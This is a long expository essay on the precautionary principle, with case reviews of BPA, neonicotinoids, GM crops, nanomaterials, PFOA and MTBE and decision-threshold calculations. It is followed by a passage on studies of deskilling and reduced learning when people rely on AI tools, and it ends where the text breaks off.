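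Regulators usually set a safe dose by finding an amount that does not harm animals and dividing it by a safety factor. In 2010 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) started from 5 milligrams of bisphenol A a day per kilogram of body weight, which it judged harmless to rats, and divided by 100 to get 50 micrograms. But Gies and Soto, in *Bisphenol A*, counted at least 46 studies in which animals showed effects at or below that dose. In some experiments a medium dose had a greater effect than a high one, as can happen with hormones. Where this happens, a harmless high dose does not guarantee that a lower one is safe.

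EFSA had rejected the low-dose studies, mainly because they used few animals, tested only one or two doses, or conflicted with other studies. Gies and Soto thought this excluded some of the best academic research. They also showed that 94 of 104 government-funded studies had found harm, while none of the 11 funded by chemical companies had. This difference does not by itself prove that the companies biased their results, because academic scientists often study the effects they most expect to find, and journals are more likely to publish positive results.

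The safe dose depended enormously on which studies an agency accepted:

| Assessment | Main evidence | Safe daily dose, in nanograms per kg of body weight |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA, 2010 | Standard tests on rats | 50,000 |
| Gies and Soto's calculation from a study some Nordic countries accepted | Behaviour of rodents | 130 |
| Gies and Soto's calculation from studies an American agency accepted | Development of mice | 8 |
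| EFSA, 2015 | Kidney changes in mice | 4,000 |
| EFSA, 2023 | Immune cells in mice | 0.2 |
| German risk assessment institute (BfR), 2023 | Male fertility in rodents | 200 |

Gies and Soto advised ending all uses that bring people into close contact with BPA through food or the environment. The EU had already banned it in baby bottles in 2011.

EFSA's 2023 limit for BPA is 250,000 times lower than its 2010 limit and 40 times lower than the strictest figure Gies and Soto calculated. EFSA's experts estimated that BPA began to increase the number of certain immune cells at a dose equivalent to 8.2 nanograms in people, and they divided that dose by 50 to set the limit. People of all ages were consuming more than the limit, so the experts concluded that BPA in food was a health concern.

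The BfR and the European Medicines Agency disagreed, objecting that a change in the immune cells of mice is not a disease and that nobody had shown it leads to one in people. The BfR's own limit was 1,000 times higher than EFSA's, and the BfR did not expect people to exceed it. The US Food and Drug Administration had also concluded in 2018, after a large government study of rats, that authorised uses of BPA were safe.

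The European Commission followed EFSA and in December 2024 banned BPA in materials that touch food, giving most manufacturers until July 2026 to comply. The warning has therefore gained a lot of support, but that support comes from a new reading of animal experiments rather than a clear count of people harmed. If the BfR is right, the ban goes further than the health risk justifies.

### Neonicotinoids and bees

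In 1994 French beekeepers reported that many honeybees were failing to return to their hives or were hovering disoriented in front of them. They suspected Gaucho, a seed coating made by the German company Bayer. Its active ingredient, imidacloprid, is a neonicotinoid, an insecticide that spreads through the whole plant as it grows, including the pollen and nectar. France eventually banned Gaucho on sunflowers and maize. In the 2013 volume, Laura Maxim and Jeroen van der Sluijs argued that the case exposed major weaknesses in how regulators approved pesticides. The European Environment Agency printed Bayer's objections and a reply alongside the chapter.

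The warning about neonicotinoids was less of a prediction than the one about phones, because several countries had already restricted these insecticides, and EFSA identified risks to bees from three of them the same month the report appeared. But scientists still had little evidence about how the insecticides affected bees in ordinary fields.

Maj Rundlöf and colleagues tested this in 2015 on sixteen fields of oilseed rape in Sweden, half of them sown with treated seed. Wild bees were scarcer around the treated fields, and bumblebee colonies there grew less. They found no significant effect on honeybee colonies, although their experiment could have detected only a fairly large one. Two years later, Ben Woodcock and colleagues published a larger trial, partly funded by pesticide companies, in three countries. Honeybee colonies near treated crops in Hungary had 24 per cent fewer workers the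 following spring, but those in Germany were not harmed in this way. The bees in Germany had more wild flowers to feed on and less disease, which may explain the difference.

In 2013, the EU restricted the three insecticides on crops that attract bees, and in 2018 it banned all outdoor use of them after EFSA confirmed the risks. Some governments kept granting emergency exemptions for treated seeds until the EU's highest court ruled against this in 2023. The United States has not imposed a comparable ban.

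The evidence now supports the warning that neonicotinoids can harm bees in normal farming, and the evidence is strongest for wild species. It does not show how many of the French beekeepers' losses Gaucho caused, because parasites, disease and lack of food also kill honeybees.

### Genetically modified crops

The chapter on genetically modified (GM) crops is harder to test because it was mainly about what kind of farming governments should support. David Quist and his co-authors argued that GM crops suit large farms that grow a single crop and rely on bought chemicals and fuel. They also thought patents on seeds discouraged other inventions. They preferred agroecology, in which farmers use local knowledge and natural processes, and thought it would serve poor farmers better.

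Some later evidence counts against the report's warnings about GM crops. In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined the results of 147 studies and found that GM crops had raised yields by 22 per cent and farmers' profits by 68 per cent on average, with larger gains in developing countries. These averages come mostly from crops that resist insects or tolerate weedkillers, and they do not show whether governments would have achieved more by spending the same money on agroecology.

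In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine found no good evidence that foods from existing GM crops were riskier to eat than other foods. But they also found that weeds had become resistant to the weedkillers used with some GM crops, causing a major problem for farmers, and that the crops had not visibly sped up the long-term growth of American yields. The concern about patents and corporate control also remains. Mergers in 2017 and 2018 left four companies with much of the world's seed and pesticide business.

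Governments remain divided over GM crops. Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban them on their own territory without showing that the crops are dangerous, and many have done so. In December 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the GM rules. These plants contain changes that could also arise through ordinary breeding. The case that GM food is unsafe to eat now looks weaker than in 2013. The chapter's main argument, about the better path for farming, remains unsettled.

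### Nanomaterials

Nanomaterials contain particles or fibres so small that they can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. For example, a material that is harmless in bulk may enter cells or react more readily as a nanoparticle. Steffen Foss Hansen, who also led the false-alarm study, and four co-authors warned that companies were developing nanomaterials without clear rules for making them safe, and that the law had not kept up with the technology.

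The report's warning about nanomaterials covered thousands of materials, so no single study could confirm or refute it. One early concern was that long, stiff carbon nanotubes might injure the lungs as asbestos does. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic because it caused mesothelioma and other tumours in rodents. The agency found too little evidence to classify the other types.

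Regulators disagreed about titanium dioxide, a white food colouring that contains some nanoparticles and is used in sweets and chewing gum. In 2021 EFSA said it could no longer consider the colouring safe. It had not shown that the colouring harms anyone, but it could not rule out damage to DNA. The EU banned the colouring in food the following year. British advisers thought EFSA's conclusion went further than the evidence, and in 2023 an expert committee of the World Health Organization and FAO again found no need to limit how much people eat. The disagreement was largely about how much doubt about a food additive's safety is acceptable, and a colouring has no health benefit to weigh against that doubt.

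The EU has also closed part of the legal gap that Hansen and his co-authors described. Since 2020, companies that register chemicals there have had to supply specific information about any nanoforms. Nobody has linked nanomaterials to a large outbreak of disease, but many have been widely used for less time than asbestos takes to cause mesothelioma.

### Teflon and the unresolved alarms

Hansen and Tickner's list describes the alarm over Teflon as a claim that it "causes health problems in humans". This confuses Teflon with PFOA, a chemical that factories used to make it. Teflon, the non-stick coating on frying pans, is a solid that hardly reacts with anything, while PFOA does not break down in nature and stays in the human body for years.

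DuPont released PFOA from a Teflon factory in West Virginia, and the chemical got into local drinking water. As part of a legal settlement, about 69,000 people gave blood samples and health information. By 2012 a panel of three epidemiologists had found a "probable link" between PFOA and six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high blood pressure in pregnancy and high cholesterol. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified PFOA as an established human carcinogen in 2023. It relied mainly on animal experiments and on signs of cancer-related changes in exposed people, because it considered the direct evidence of cancer in people limited.

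Countries agreed in 2019 to phase out PFOA under the Stockholm Convention, which also covers PCBs. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency limited it in drinking water to 4 parts per trillion. Warnings about the manufacture of Teflon have proved correct, but there is still little evidence that cooking with an intact non-stick pan harms people.

Evidence has also weakened two other alarms on the unresolved list, over mobile phones and the safety of GM food, and strengthened a third about baby bottles, which apparently concerned BPA. Counting Teflon, two alarms have been strengthened and two weakened. This split resembles the earlier calculation's assumption that half of the unresolved alarms would prove false, but these four were picked because the evidence on them had changed, so they cannot show how the other 28 will turn out.

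### How many of the warnings were right

| Warning | Evidence now | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones may cause brain tumours | No increase in the largest review of human studies; tumours in some male rats | Weakened |
| BPA may be harmful at doses regulators call safe | EFSA agrees and has cut its limit; German, American and other European agencies dispute the size of the risk | Supported |
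| Neonicotinoids harm bees, and approval tests miss it | Field experiments show harm to wild bees and, in some places, honeybees | Supported |
| GM crops steer farming in a worse direction than agroecology | Higher yields and profits, but resistant weeds and a concentrated seed industry | Open |
| Nanomaterials are spreading without adequate safety rules | Danger from one type of nanotube in animals; agencies disagree about titanium dioxide; rules have improved | Open |
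| PFOA, used to make Teflon, harms people (from the false-alarm list, not a 2013 warning) | Probable links to six conditions; classified as a human carcinogen | Supported |

PFOA does not count for or against the 2013 volume's judgement, because Hansen and Tickner did not take a side on it. Of the other five warnings, two have gained support, one has lost it and two are still open. Leaving out the open cases, the volume's success rate is two out of three, but with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 99 per cent. The result also depends on counting neonicotinoids, for which much of the evidence already existed, and on following EFSA instead of the BfR on BPA.

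If the two unresolved warnings both prove right, the volume will have been right about four of its five warnings, and if both prove wrong, about two. A critic cannot call nanomaterials a false alarm just because no epidemic has appeared, but the European Environment Agency cannot yet claim to have spotted a hazard early either.

Readers could not have judged which warning would hold up by whether its authors were involved in the dispute. Hardell had produced much of the evidence for a risk from phones, and Ana Soto had done experiments on BPA. Both criticised official reviewers for dismissing research like theirs and pointed to industry money on the other side. Later reviewers with more data moved away from Hardell's position and, at least at EFSA, towards Soto's.

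## What past cases can show, and when to act on an uncertain warning

The five warnings in the 2013 volume are too few to show how often such warnings prove right. The 2001 report followed its hazards for much longer, but it cannot show this either, because its editors chose hazards whose harm was already well established.

### What cases chosen for their harm leave out

Case histories chosen because the warnings were true cannot show how often warnings are true. Social scientists call this problem selection on the outcome. Suppose scientists gave 1,000 warnings over a century, 100 of them true, and an editor published histories of fourteen of the true ones. All fourteen warnings would have deserved more attention. But the editor could have published the same histories if scientists had given only 150 warnings, 100 of them true. Readers could not tell from the histories whether to expect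 a new warning to be true one time in ten or two times in three.

This also makes it hard to learn what a true warning looks like. In several of the histories, defenders of a product attacked the scientists who raised the alarm, so a reader might take such an attack as a sign of a real hazard. Vlek's *A Precautionary-Principled Approach Towards Uncertain Risks* (2009) sets out Bayes' theorem, the formula for judging such signs. It multiplies the odds that a hazard is real by the ratio of how often the sign appears with real hazards to how often it appears with false alarms. If 10 per cent of warnings are true, and companies attack 90 per cent of the true ones but only 30 per cent of the false ones, an attack raises the probability of a real hazard from 10 to 25 per cent. If they attack 90 per cent of the false ones too, the probability stays at 10 per cent. The case histories offer some evidence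 about how often companies attack true warnings, but none about how often they attack false ones. Mazur's 31 news stories were better suited to comparing the two because they included both true and false warnings.

Hindsight also makes the early signal look clearer than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people read about historical events, such as a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas. Readers who were told how an event had ended rated that ending as more likely than readers who were not told, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. The 2001 editors asked their authors to judge past decisions by the spirit of the times, but Fischhoff's results suggest people cannot do this reliably just by trying.

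Selected cases can still establish that a mechanism exists and show how it works. Garnett and Parsons, who also used selected cases in their study of EU law, explain that such samples are for examining a phenomenon, not for measuring how common it is. One well-documented example is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. Minamata showed that a healthy mother can have a poisoned child, and leaded petrol showed that an industry can pay for nearly all the research on its own product for decades.

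Past cases can also reveal a mechanism that should operate elsewhere. According to the European Environment Agency, regulators acted promptly on three hazards after only four to seven cases of illness: DES, which caused cancers in the daughters of women who took it; vinyl chloride, which caused cancers in plastics workers; and the pesticide DBCP, which lowered sperm counts in men who made it. The cancers were so rare that a handful was obviously abnormal. Asbestos caused far more lung cancers, but they were hard to distinguish from those caused by smoking. This contrast depends on arithmetic, so it should also hold for hazards that editors did not select as case studies. The same reasoning does not support a claim that companies usually hide the dangers of their products, because that claim is about frequency.

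### How likely a hazard must be to justify action

We cannot learn from the histories how likely a new warning is to be true, but we can calculate how likely it must be to justify acting. Let *C* be the cost of a precaution, *H* the harm it would prevent if the hazard is real, and *p* the probability that the hazard is real. Acting costs *C* whether or not the hazard is real, while doing nothing leads to an average loss of *pH*. Acting is therefore better when *pH* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*.

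With *C* = 1 and *H* = 10, the threshold *C*/*H* is 10 per cent. If ten warnings each have a 10 per cent chance of being true, on average nine will be false. Acting on all ten costs 10 and prevents a harm of 10, so acting breaks even at nine false alarms for each true one. The same division, $225 million by $3.9 billion, gives the 6 per cent chance that would have justified the American swine flu programme financially.

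Vlek, a psychologist who chaired a Dutch advisory committee on precaution, derived the threshold in a slightly different form. In his example, railway officials learn of an unattended suitcase on a crowded train between Amsterdam and The Hague. He scores the outcomes from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. Letting the trains run scores 100 if the suitcase is harmless and 0 if it is dangerous, while stopping them scores 60 and 80 respectively. A needless stop loses 40 points and a justified one gains 80, so the officials should stop the trains if the probability of danger is above 40/(40 + 80), or 33 per cent. (In the terms used above, *C* is 40 and *H* is 120, because the gain of 80 is the harm avoided minus the 40 points lost by stopping.) If the officials consider any stop minor compared with an explosion, the scores for stopping might be 90 and 95, and the threshold falls to 9.5 per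 cent. At a 20 per cent chance of danger, they should therefore stop the trains under the second set of scores but not the first.

*H* can be as uncertain as *p*. In 1988 the British government could have bought the cattle visibly sick with BSE for about £1.5 million. If that had saved even 1 per cent of the £4.2 billion that the government later expected to spend on the crisis, a probability of less than 4 per cent would have justified the purchase. Slaughtering the national herd would have cost at least £12 billion, and scientists at the end of the 1990s still thought the disease might kill anywhere from a hundred people to a million. If slaughter would have prevented all those deaths, and each is given a notional value of £1 million, then a probability of 1.2 per cent would have been enough to justify it with a million deaths, but even certainty would not have been enough with a hundred.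 The calculation supports buying the sick cattle on almost any assumption but gives little guidance about slaughtering the herd.

Likewise, a regulator who relaxes the standard of evidence will catch more real hazards but also restrict more harmless products. In the following example, regulators receive 100 warnings, of which 10 are true, and each precaution costs 1.

| Standard | Real hazards restricted | Harmless products restricted | Net benefit if *H* = 5 | Net benefit if *H* = 10 | Net benefit if *H* = 20 |
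|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 | 2 | 14 | 34 | 74 |
| Relaxed | 9 | 45 | −9 | 36 | 126 |

No single standard is best for all three levels of harm. Vlek would have scientists estimate the probability of a hazard and report how many more false alarms a looser standard would bring. Decision-makers would then judge how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The value of waiting for information

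Officials can often postpone a decision while researchers learn more. For a warning exactly at the threshold, with a 10 per cent probability, *C* = 1 and *H* = 10, acting and not acting both have an expected cost of 1. An instant and perfectly reliable test would let officials take the precaution only if the hazard were real, which would cut the expected cost to 0.1, so the test would be worth up to 0.9. If it detected only 80 per cent of real hazards and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of harmless products, it would be worth 0.63. A study as weak as the earlier example with 200 workers would be worth about 0.17.

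Real research also takes time, and whether to wait for it depends on which mistakes people can undo. Persson (2016), in *What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?*, imagines a county with high unemployment that wants to stock a lake with a fish popular among anglers, though researchers suspect that the fish could be invasive. Suppose that the fishery would be worth 0.1 units a year for ten years, that an invasion would do 10 units of permanent damage, and that a year of tests in closed ponds would settle whether the fish is invasive. If the probability that it is invasive is *p*, releasing it at once has an expected loss of 10*p*. If the county waits, it loses the first year's 0.1, plus the other 0.9 if the fish proves invasive and the county abandons the plan, for an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.9*p*. The county should therefore wait if *p* is above about 1.1 per cent.

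Now suppose that a power station may be causing damage of 1 a year for ten years, and that a filter costing 1 would stop it immediately. The owner cannot recover the money once the filter is built, and a study will again show in a year whether the emissions are harmful. Building at once costs 1. Waiting costs nothing if the emissions are harmless. If they are harmful, waiting costs 2, because the owner bears a year of damage and then pays for the filter. The owner should build at once only if *p* is above 50 per cent.

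*C* and *H* are the same in both examples, so the simple rule would set the threshold at 10 per cent. Irreversible harm lowers it to about 1 per cent, and irreversible investment raises it to 50 per cent. Many real decisions involve both effects, a conflict that the economist Robert Pindyck analysed in environmental policy in 2000. Equipment to remove sulphur from smoke was expensive and had little other use, but acidified lakes take a long time to recover. Sometimes the irreversible investment is in the hazard itself, as when refineries and engine makers committed themselves to leaded petrol. A pause before they did so would have cost much less than a ban afterwards.

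Persson thinks irreversibility justifies extra caution only when the loss is also severe and the thing lost is irreplaceable. Crushing a boulder for gravel is irreversible, but it doesn't call for extra caution. He borrows a comparison with insurance companies, which try to maximise their expected profit except where a decision could bankrupt them. This points to a limit of the simple threshold. Nine false alarms and one true one balance out over many decisions only for someone who can survive the one loss.

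### The risks that precaution brings

The calculations so far have treated a precaution as harmless apart from its cost. Critics of the precautionary principle argue that precautions can also injure people and damage the environment.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein directed this argument at the strong versions of the principle, which demand regulation until someone has shown that an activity is safe. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and a regulator that holds back a new drug may leave patients untreated. If a regulator must avoid every step that might cause harm, it can neither permit these things nor forbid them, and the principle "leads in no direction at all". Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, assume nature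 is benign, and worry about dangers that come easily to mind. Air travel, for instance, causes more public concern than heat waves. His objection largely doesn't apply to the weaker Rio wording, because it demands only cost-effective measures.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected to prevention as a general strategy. In an article with Adam Wildavsky for Econlib, he contrasted anticipation (preventing harm) with resilience (recovering from harm and learning from it). Anticipation works only if people know what will go wrong, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience relies on general resources such as wealth and knowledge, which also help against dangers that nobody foresaw. Money spent on preventing a small risk can't go towards these resources. The article cites Peter Huber's estimate that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 per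 cent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter dated four days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident began, Wildavsky denied that the accident had refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He made an exception in *Searching for Safety* (1988), agreeing that society should sometimes try to prevent certain large-scale harms.

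Giandomenico Majone (*What Price Safety?*, 2002) also allowed precaution a limited role, for example against an imminent danger of irreversible damage, but he thought it lacked a sound logical foundation as a general approach. Vlek reports that one of his reasons was that uncertainty is a matter of degree. If a principle applies only when science is "uncertain", officials can end up treating two similar hazards very differently because they fall on either side of an arbitrary line. They may then spend more on a doubtful danger than on a well-understood one that kills more people.

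Precaution can also move costs to people who have no say in the decision. In 2001, economists at the World Bank studied strict European limits on aflatoxin, a poison from mould that grows on nuts and grain. They estimated that, compared with an international standard, the limits would prevent 1.4 deaths per billion people a year and reduce African exports by $670 million. Given the European Union's population at the time, the limits would have prevented about one death there every two years.

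### MTBE as a test of the argument

The petrol additive MTBE is one of the best examples of a remedy that caused a new problem. American refiners began using it in 1979 as they removed lead because, like lead, it prevented engines from knocking. In 1990 Congress required petrol in the most polluted cities to contain more oxygen to make it burn more cleanly, and many refiners complied by adding more MTBE.

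MTBE dissolves in water far more easily than most other ingredients of petrol, and soil bacteria are slow to break it down. It leaked from underground storage tanks and travelled through groundwater into wells. In 1996 Santa Monica, California, closed wells that had supplied about half of its drinking water. In 1999 an expert panel told the US Environmental Protection Agency that 5 to 10 per cent of water supplies in the areas using the most MTBE contained detectable amounts. About 1 per cent had more than 20 parts per billion, roughly the level at which some people can taste or smell it. California ordered a phase-out that year, and American refiners had largely stopped using MTBE by 2006. High doses cause tumours in rodents, but scientists have not established that MTBE causes cancer in people, so the clearest damage was spoiled water and the cost of cleaning it.

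This supports the critics' claim that a measure against one danger can create another. It is weaker evidence against precaution, because lead was a well-established hazard by the time MTBE replaced it. Refiners could also have used ethanol, and the information that counted against MTBE was already available. In a footnote about the 2001 report, Sunstein himself mentions MTBE as a real risk that governments responded to too slowly. Most of the research also came late. Grandjean's search for the European Environment Agency found 542 articles with MTBE in the title, and 411 of them appeared between 2000 and 2009, after California had decided to phase it out.

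The decision rule can include the risk from a substitute. If the substitute has a probability *q* of causing harm *S*, the precaution is worthwhile when *pH* exceeds *C* + *qS*. With *C* = 1 and *H* = 10, a 10 per cent chance that the substitute causes harm of 5 raises the threshold for *p* from 10 to 15 per cent. By the time refiners removed lead, *p* was close to 1 and *H* was very large, so even a much worse substitute than MTBE could have been an improvement over lead, though ethanol might have been a better choice than MTBE.

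### How defenders of precaution reply

Vlek agrees with Sunstein that there are risks on both sides but rejects his conclusion that precaution is useless. Every decision has at least two options, and people still have to compare them when the danger on one side is uncertain. Gee's working definition of the precautionary principle also requires this comparison. These replies rebut the charge that precaution leads to paralysis, but they also make precaution look more like the ordinary weighing of costs and benefits that Sunstein wanted.

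Persson tries to preserve a difference between the two. He interprets the principle as a list of four circumstances that justify more caution than a normal cost-benefit analysis would recommend:

- Important values are at stake that such analyses tend to underrate, such as health and the environment.
- The harm could be severe and irreversible, and the thing lost irreplaceable.
- Acting in time matters at least as much as being right.
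- Missing a real hazard would be worse than acting on a false alarm.

Persson applies this to a pesticide that kills a dangerous parasite but damages an ecosystem. The principle does not settle whether to use the pesticide. It requires only that people take more care over both human health and the ecosystem than a cost-benefit analysis would, perhaps by spraying only at certain times of year. This avoids Sunstein's contradiction but leaves the hardest choice to the people affected. Taking more care over everything also uses money that could have reduced other risks, which was Wildavsky's complaint.

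The histories of slow diseases are a better answer to Wildavsky, because people can learn from food poisoning in time to change course, but not from a disease that takes decades to appear. Gee adds that companies bear few of the costs when their products harm others, so a competitive market may not correct the mistake. A hazard can also make a country poorer and so less resilient, as lead did by reducing children's later earnings.

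Gee would reserve precaution mainly for fields where scientists know little compared with what they have yet to learn. They know more than enough about asbestos to avoid the danger, but in 2013 they still had much to learn about nanotechnology. Because nobody can measure the ratio of known to unknown, he expands the 2001 editors' concern with persistence and spread into a longer list of features that may justify early action, including novelty, irreversible effects and the availability of alternatives. But the list gives little weight to the unforeseen benefits that a new technology may bring.

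Andy Stirling, who helped edit the 2001 report, sees precaution more as a way of widening an inquiry than as a rule for deciding. He argued in 2007 that it does not automatically lead to bans, but means comparing different technologies and policies that could serve the same purpose. In a passage that the European Environment Agency quotes, he wrote that open debate can give more of society a say in "technology choice". A wider inquiry might have brought groundwater specialists into the decision on MTBE. But it takes time, and the participants may still disagree at the end.

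### How consistently the EU applies the principle

Lawmakers and judges have to decide how much evidence is enough even though the philosophical dispute continues. Garnett and Parsons examined fifteen EU applications of the precautionary principle: eight laws, three Council or Commission decisions, and four court judgments. They called an application "strong" if it required little evidence of danger and made the producer show that a product was safe, and "weak" if it required firm evidence of harm and took account of costs.

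| | Strong | Moderate to strong | Moderate | Weak to moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Decisions and judgments | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The directive on releasing genetically modified organisms was among the strong applications, requiring developers to carry out satisfactory field tests before selling a product. A 2013 directive on offshore drilling, under which operators had to reduce the risk of a major accident until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, was among the weak ones.

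Judges usually demanded more evidence than legislators did. The EU's highest court ruled against the Netherlands for restricting foods with added vitamins, because the Dutch authorities had not shown a real threat to health. The Commission did let the Netherlands keep stricter rules on creosote, a wood preservative, after the government produced new evidence about local conditions. The judges made their main exception for BSE, upholding the 1996 ban on British beef exports although nobody had direct proof that people had caught the disease from cattle.

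Requiring different amounts of evidence in different cases can be consistent, since the *C*/*H* rule also requires less evidence when the possible harm is greater. This would explain the beef judgment. It does not easily explain the laws, because Garnett and Parsons rated the potential harm as severe for both modified organisms and offshore drilling. Different costs could justify the different standards, but Garnett and Parsons found that decision-makers rarely weighed costs and benefits as fully as the Commission's guidance recommends. Drilling accidents are also a familiar danger, so the 2013 directive may be ordinary safety regulation with a reference to precaution added.

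Syngenta, an agrochemical company with an interest in how the EU regulates pesticides and genetically modified crops, paid for the study. The study's ratings also depend on judgement, and its fifteen selected cases cannot represent all EU law. A larger project by Jonathan Wiener and colleagues compared the regulation of 100 risks in Europe and the United States and found that neither was consistently more precautionary.

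Several of the laws that Garnett and Parsons examined describe their restrictions as provisional, but none of the fifteen cases specifies what new evidence should prompt a review or who has to produce it. This weakens the 2013 report's argument that false alarms are tolerable because regulators can lift a mistaken restriction. The harm from a false alarm stays small only if someone is responsible for finding the mistake.

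## Warnings about delegating work and decisions to AI, and the evidence so far

Some warnings about AI delegation now have data behind them, while others still rest mainly on argument. They are hard to weigh as a group because people often run together four different claims:

- People lose skills they stop using.
- People approve AI output without really checking it.
- Nobody answers for a decision that people have delegated.
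- Human influence over institutions shrinks as AI replaces the people who used to take part in them.

Each of these claims can be true without the others, so evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. For example, if a hospital lets software read its scans, the doctors may keep their skills through regular practice but still approve whatever the software reports. Or they may check every result, but a patient may still be unable to find out who is responsible for a mistake.

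### Doctors' skills after routine use of AI

*Brainrot* (2026) argues that over-reliance on AI increases the risk of general cognitive decline as well as the loss of particular skills. The most discussed evidence from a real workplace comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

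Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still worked without it on some days. There were 19 doctors, with an average of almost 28 years' experience. In the three months before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations done without it, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

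Random assignment decided only which of the later examinations used the software, although *Brainrot* describes the study as if it were a randomised experiment. The drop comes from comparing two periods, and other things may have changed between them. For example, patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that they did not report how long doctors spent looking, which can make a large difference. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the Budzyń study was the only one its search found with direct evidence that doctors had lost skill.

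A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
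|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was that inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a lasting drop from 28 to about 23 per cent, so the trial does not rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one.

The two results can also both be right. When the researchers measured their unassisted work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied much on the software, since it didn't improve their results. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the two results don't come from rival research groups.

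Other studies are even more reassuring, but their evidence is weaker. Okumura and colleagues found that unassisted detection did not decline over three years of AI use, and an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result. But doctors may improve anyway over three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees taught with AI did better in later examinations, but it included only six doctors.

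Even if the Polish result is correct, patients could gain overall. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without. A clinic that gained those 8 percentage points with the software on and lost 6 with it off would find more adenomas overall if it used the software in more than 43 per cent of examinations. The loss would matter most during a breakdown, or if a doctor moved to a hospital without the software. The gain isn't certain, because Zhou's own hospital tried a similar system and saw no improvement.

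Aviation has a longer record with automation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2014 study that found automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to follow what was happening, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If the same is true of AI, tests of routine performance could miss the most important losses of skill.

### Learning with an AI assistant

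There is stronger evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them. This differs from losing a skill, because a student who never practises does not acquire the skill in the first place.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, some participants did twelve fraction problems with help from GPT-5, an OpenAI model that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent in the control group.

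That difference was probably overstated. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but someone with poor arithmetic could reach three by asking the AI. They dropped about a quarter of the control group but only 3 per cent of the AI group. In the second experiment they tested everyone before the AI was available, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71 per cent against 77). The gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in how often people gave up no longer was.

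How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. This comparison is weaker than the main one because people chose how to use the AI, though the groups had done about equally well on the earlier test. Participants also earned the same fee whether or not they solved anything, and some may have been annoyed at losing the tool.

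A larger experiment in schools found a similar pattern. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that Bastani and colleagues gave some of roughly 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. These students' practice results improved by 48 per cent, but they did 17 per cent worse than the control group in an exam without AI. A version designed to tutor students instead of answering for them partly avoided the harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes another randomised experiment, in which Shen and Tamkin found that programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library. The paper warns that none of these results establishes a lasting loss.

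Not every experiment found harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people tackled a work problem with or without AI and then answered questions about it without AI. Those who had used AI did no worse, and among less educated participants they did slightly better. But the questions came immediately afterwards and concerned the same problem, so they tested what people had taken in rather than their ability to solve a new problem alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved fewer items a minute on their own than those who had not (3.42 against 3.86), but weaker players may have been more likely to ask.

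Most of these experiments lasted minutes or weeks, but people may use AI for decades. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that these records do not show what anyone learned. Interviews give some idea of what workers fear. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of recruiters, one participant said, "I cannot do my job without ChatGPT".

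### Approval without checking

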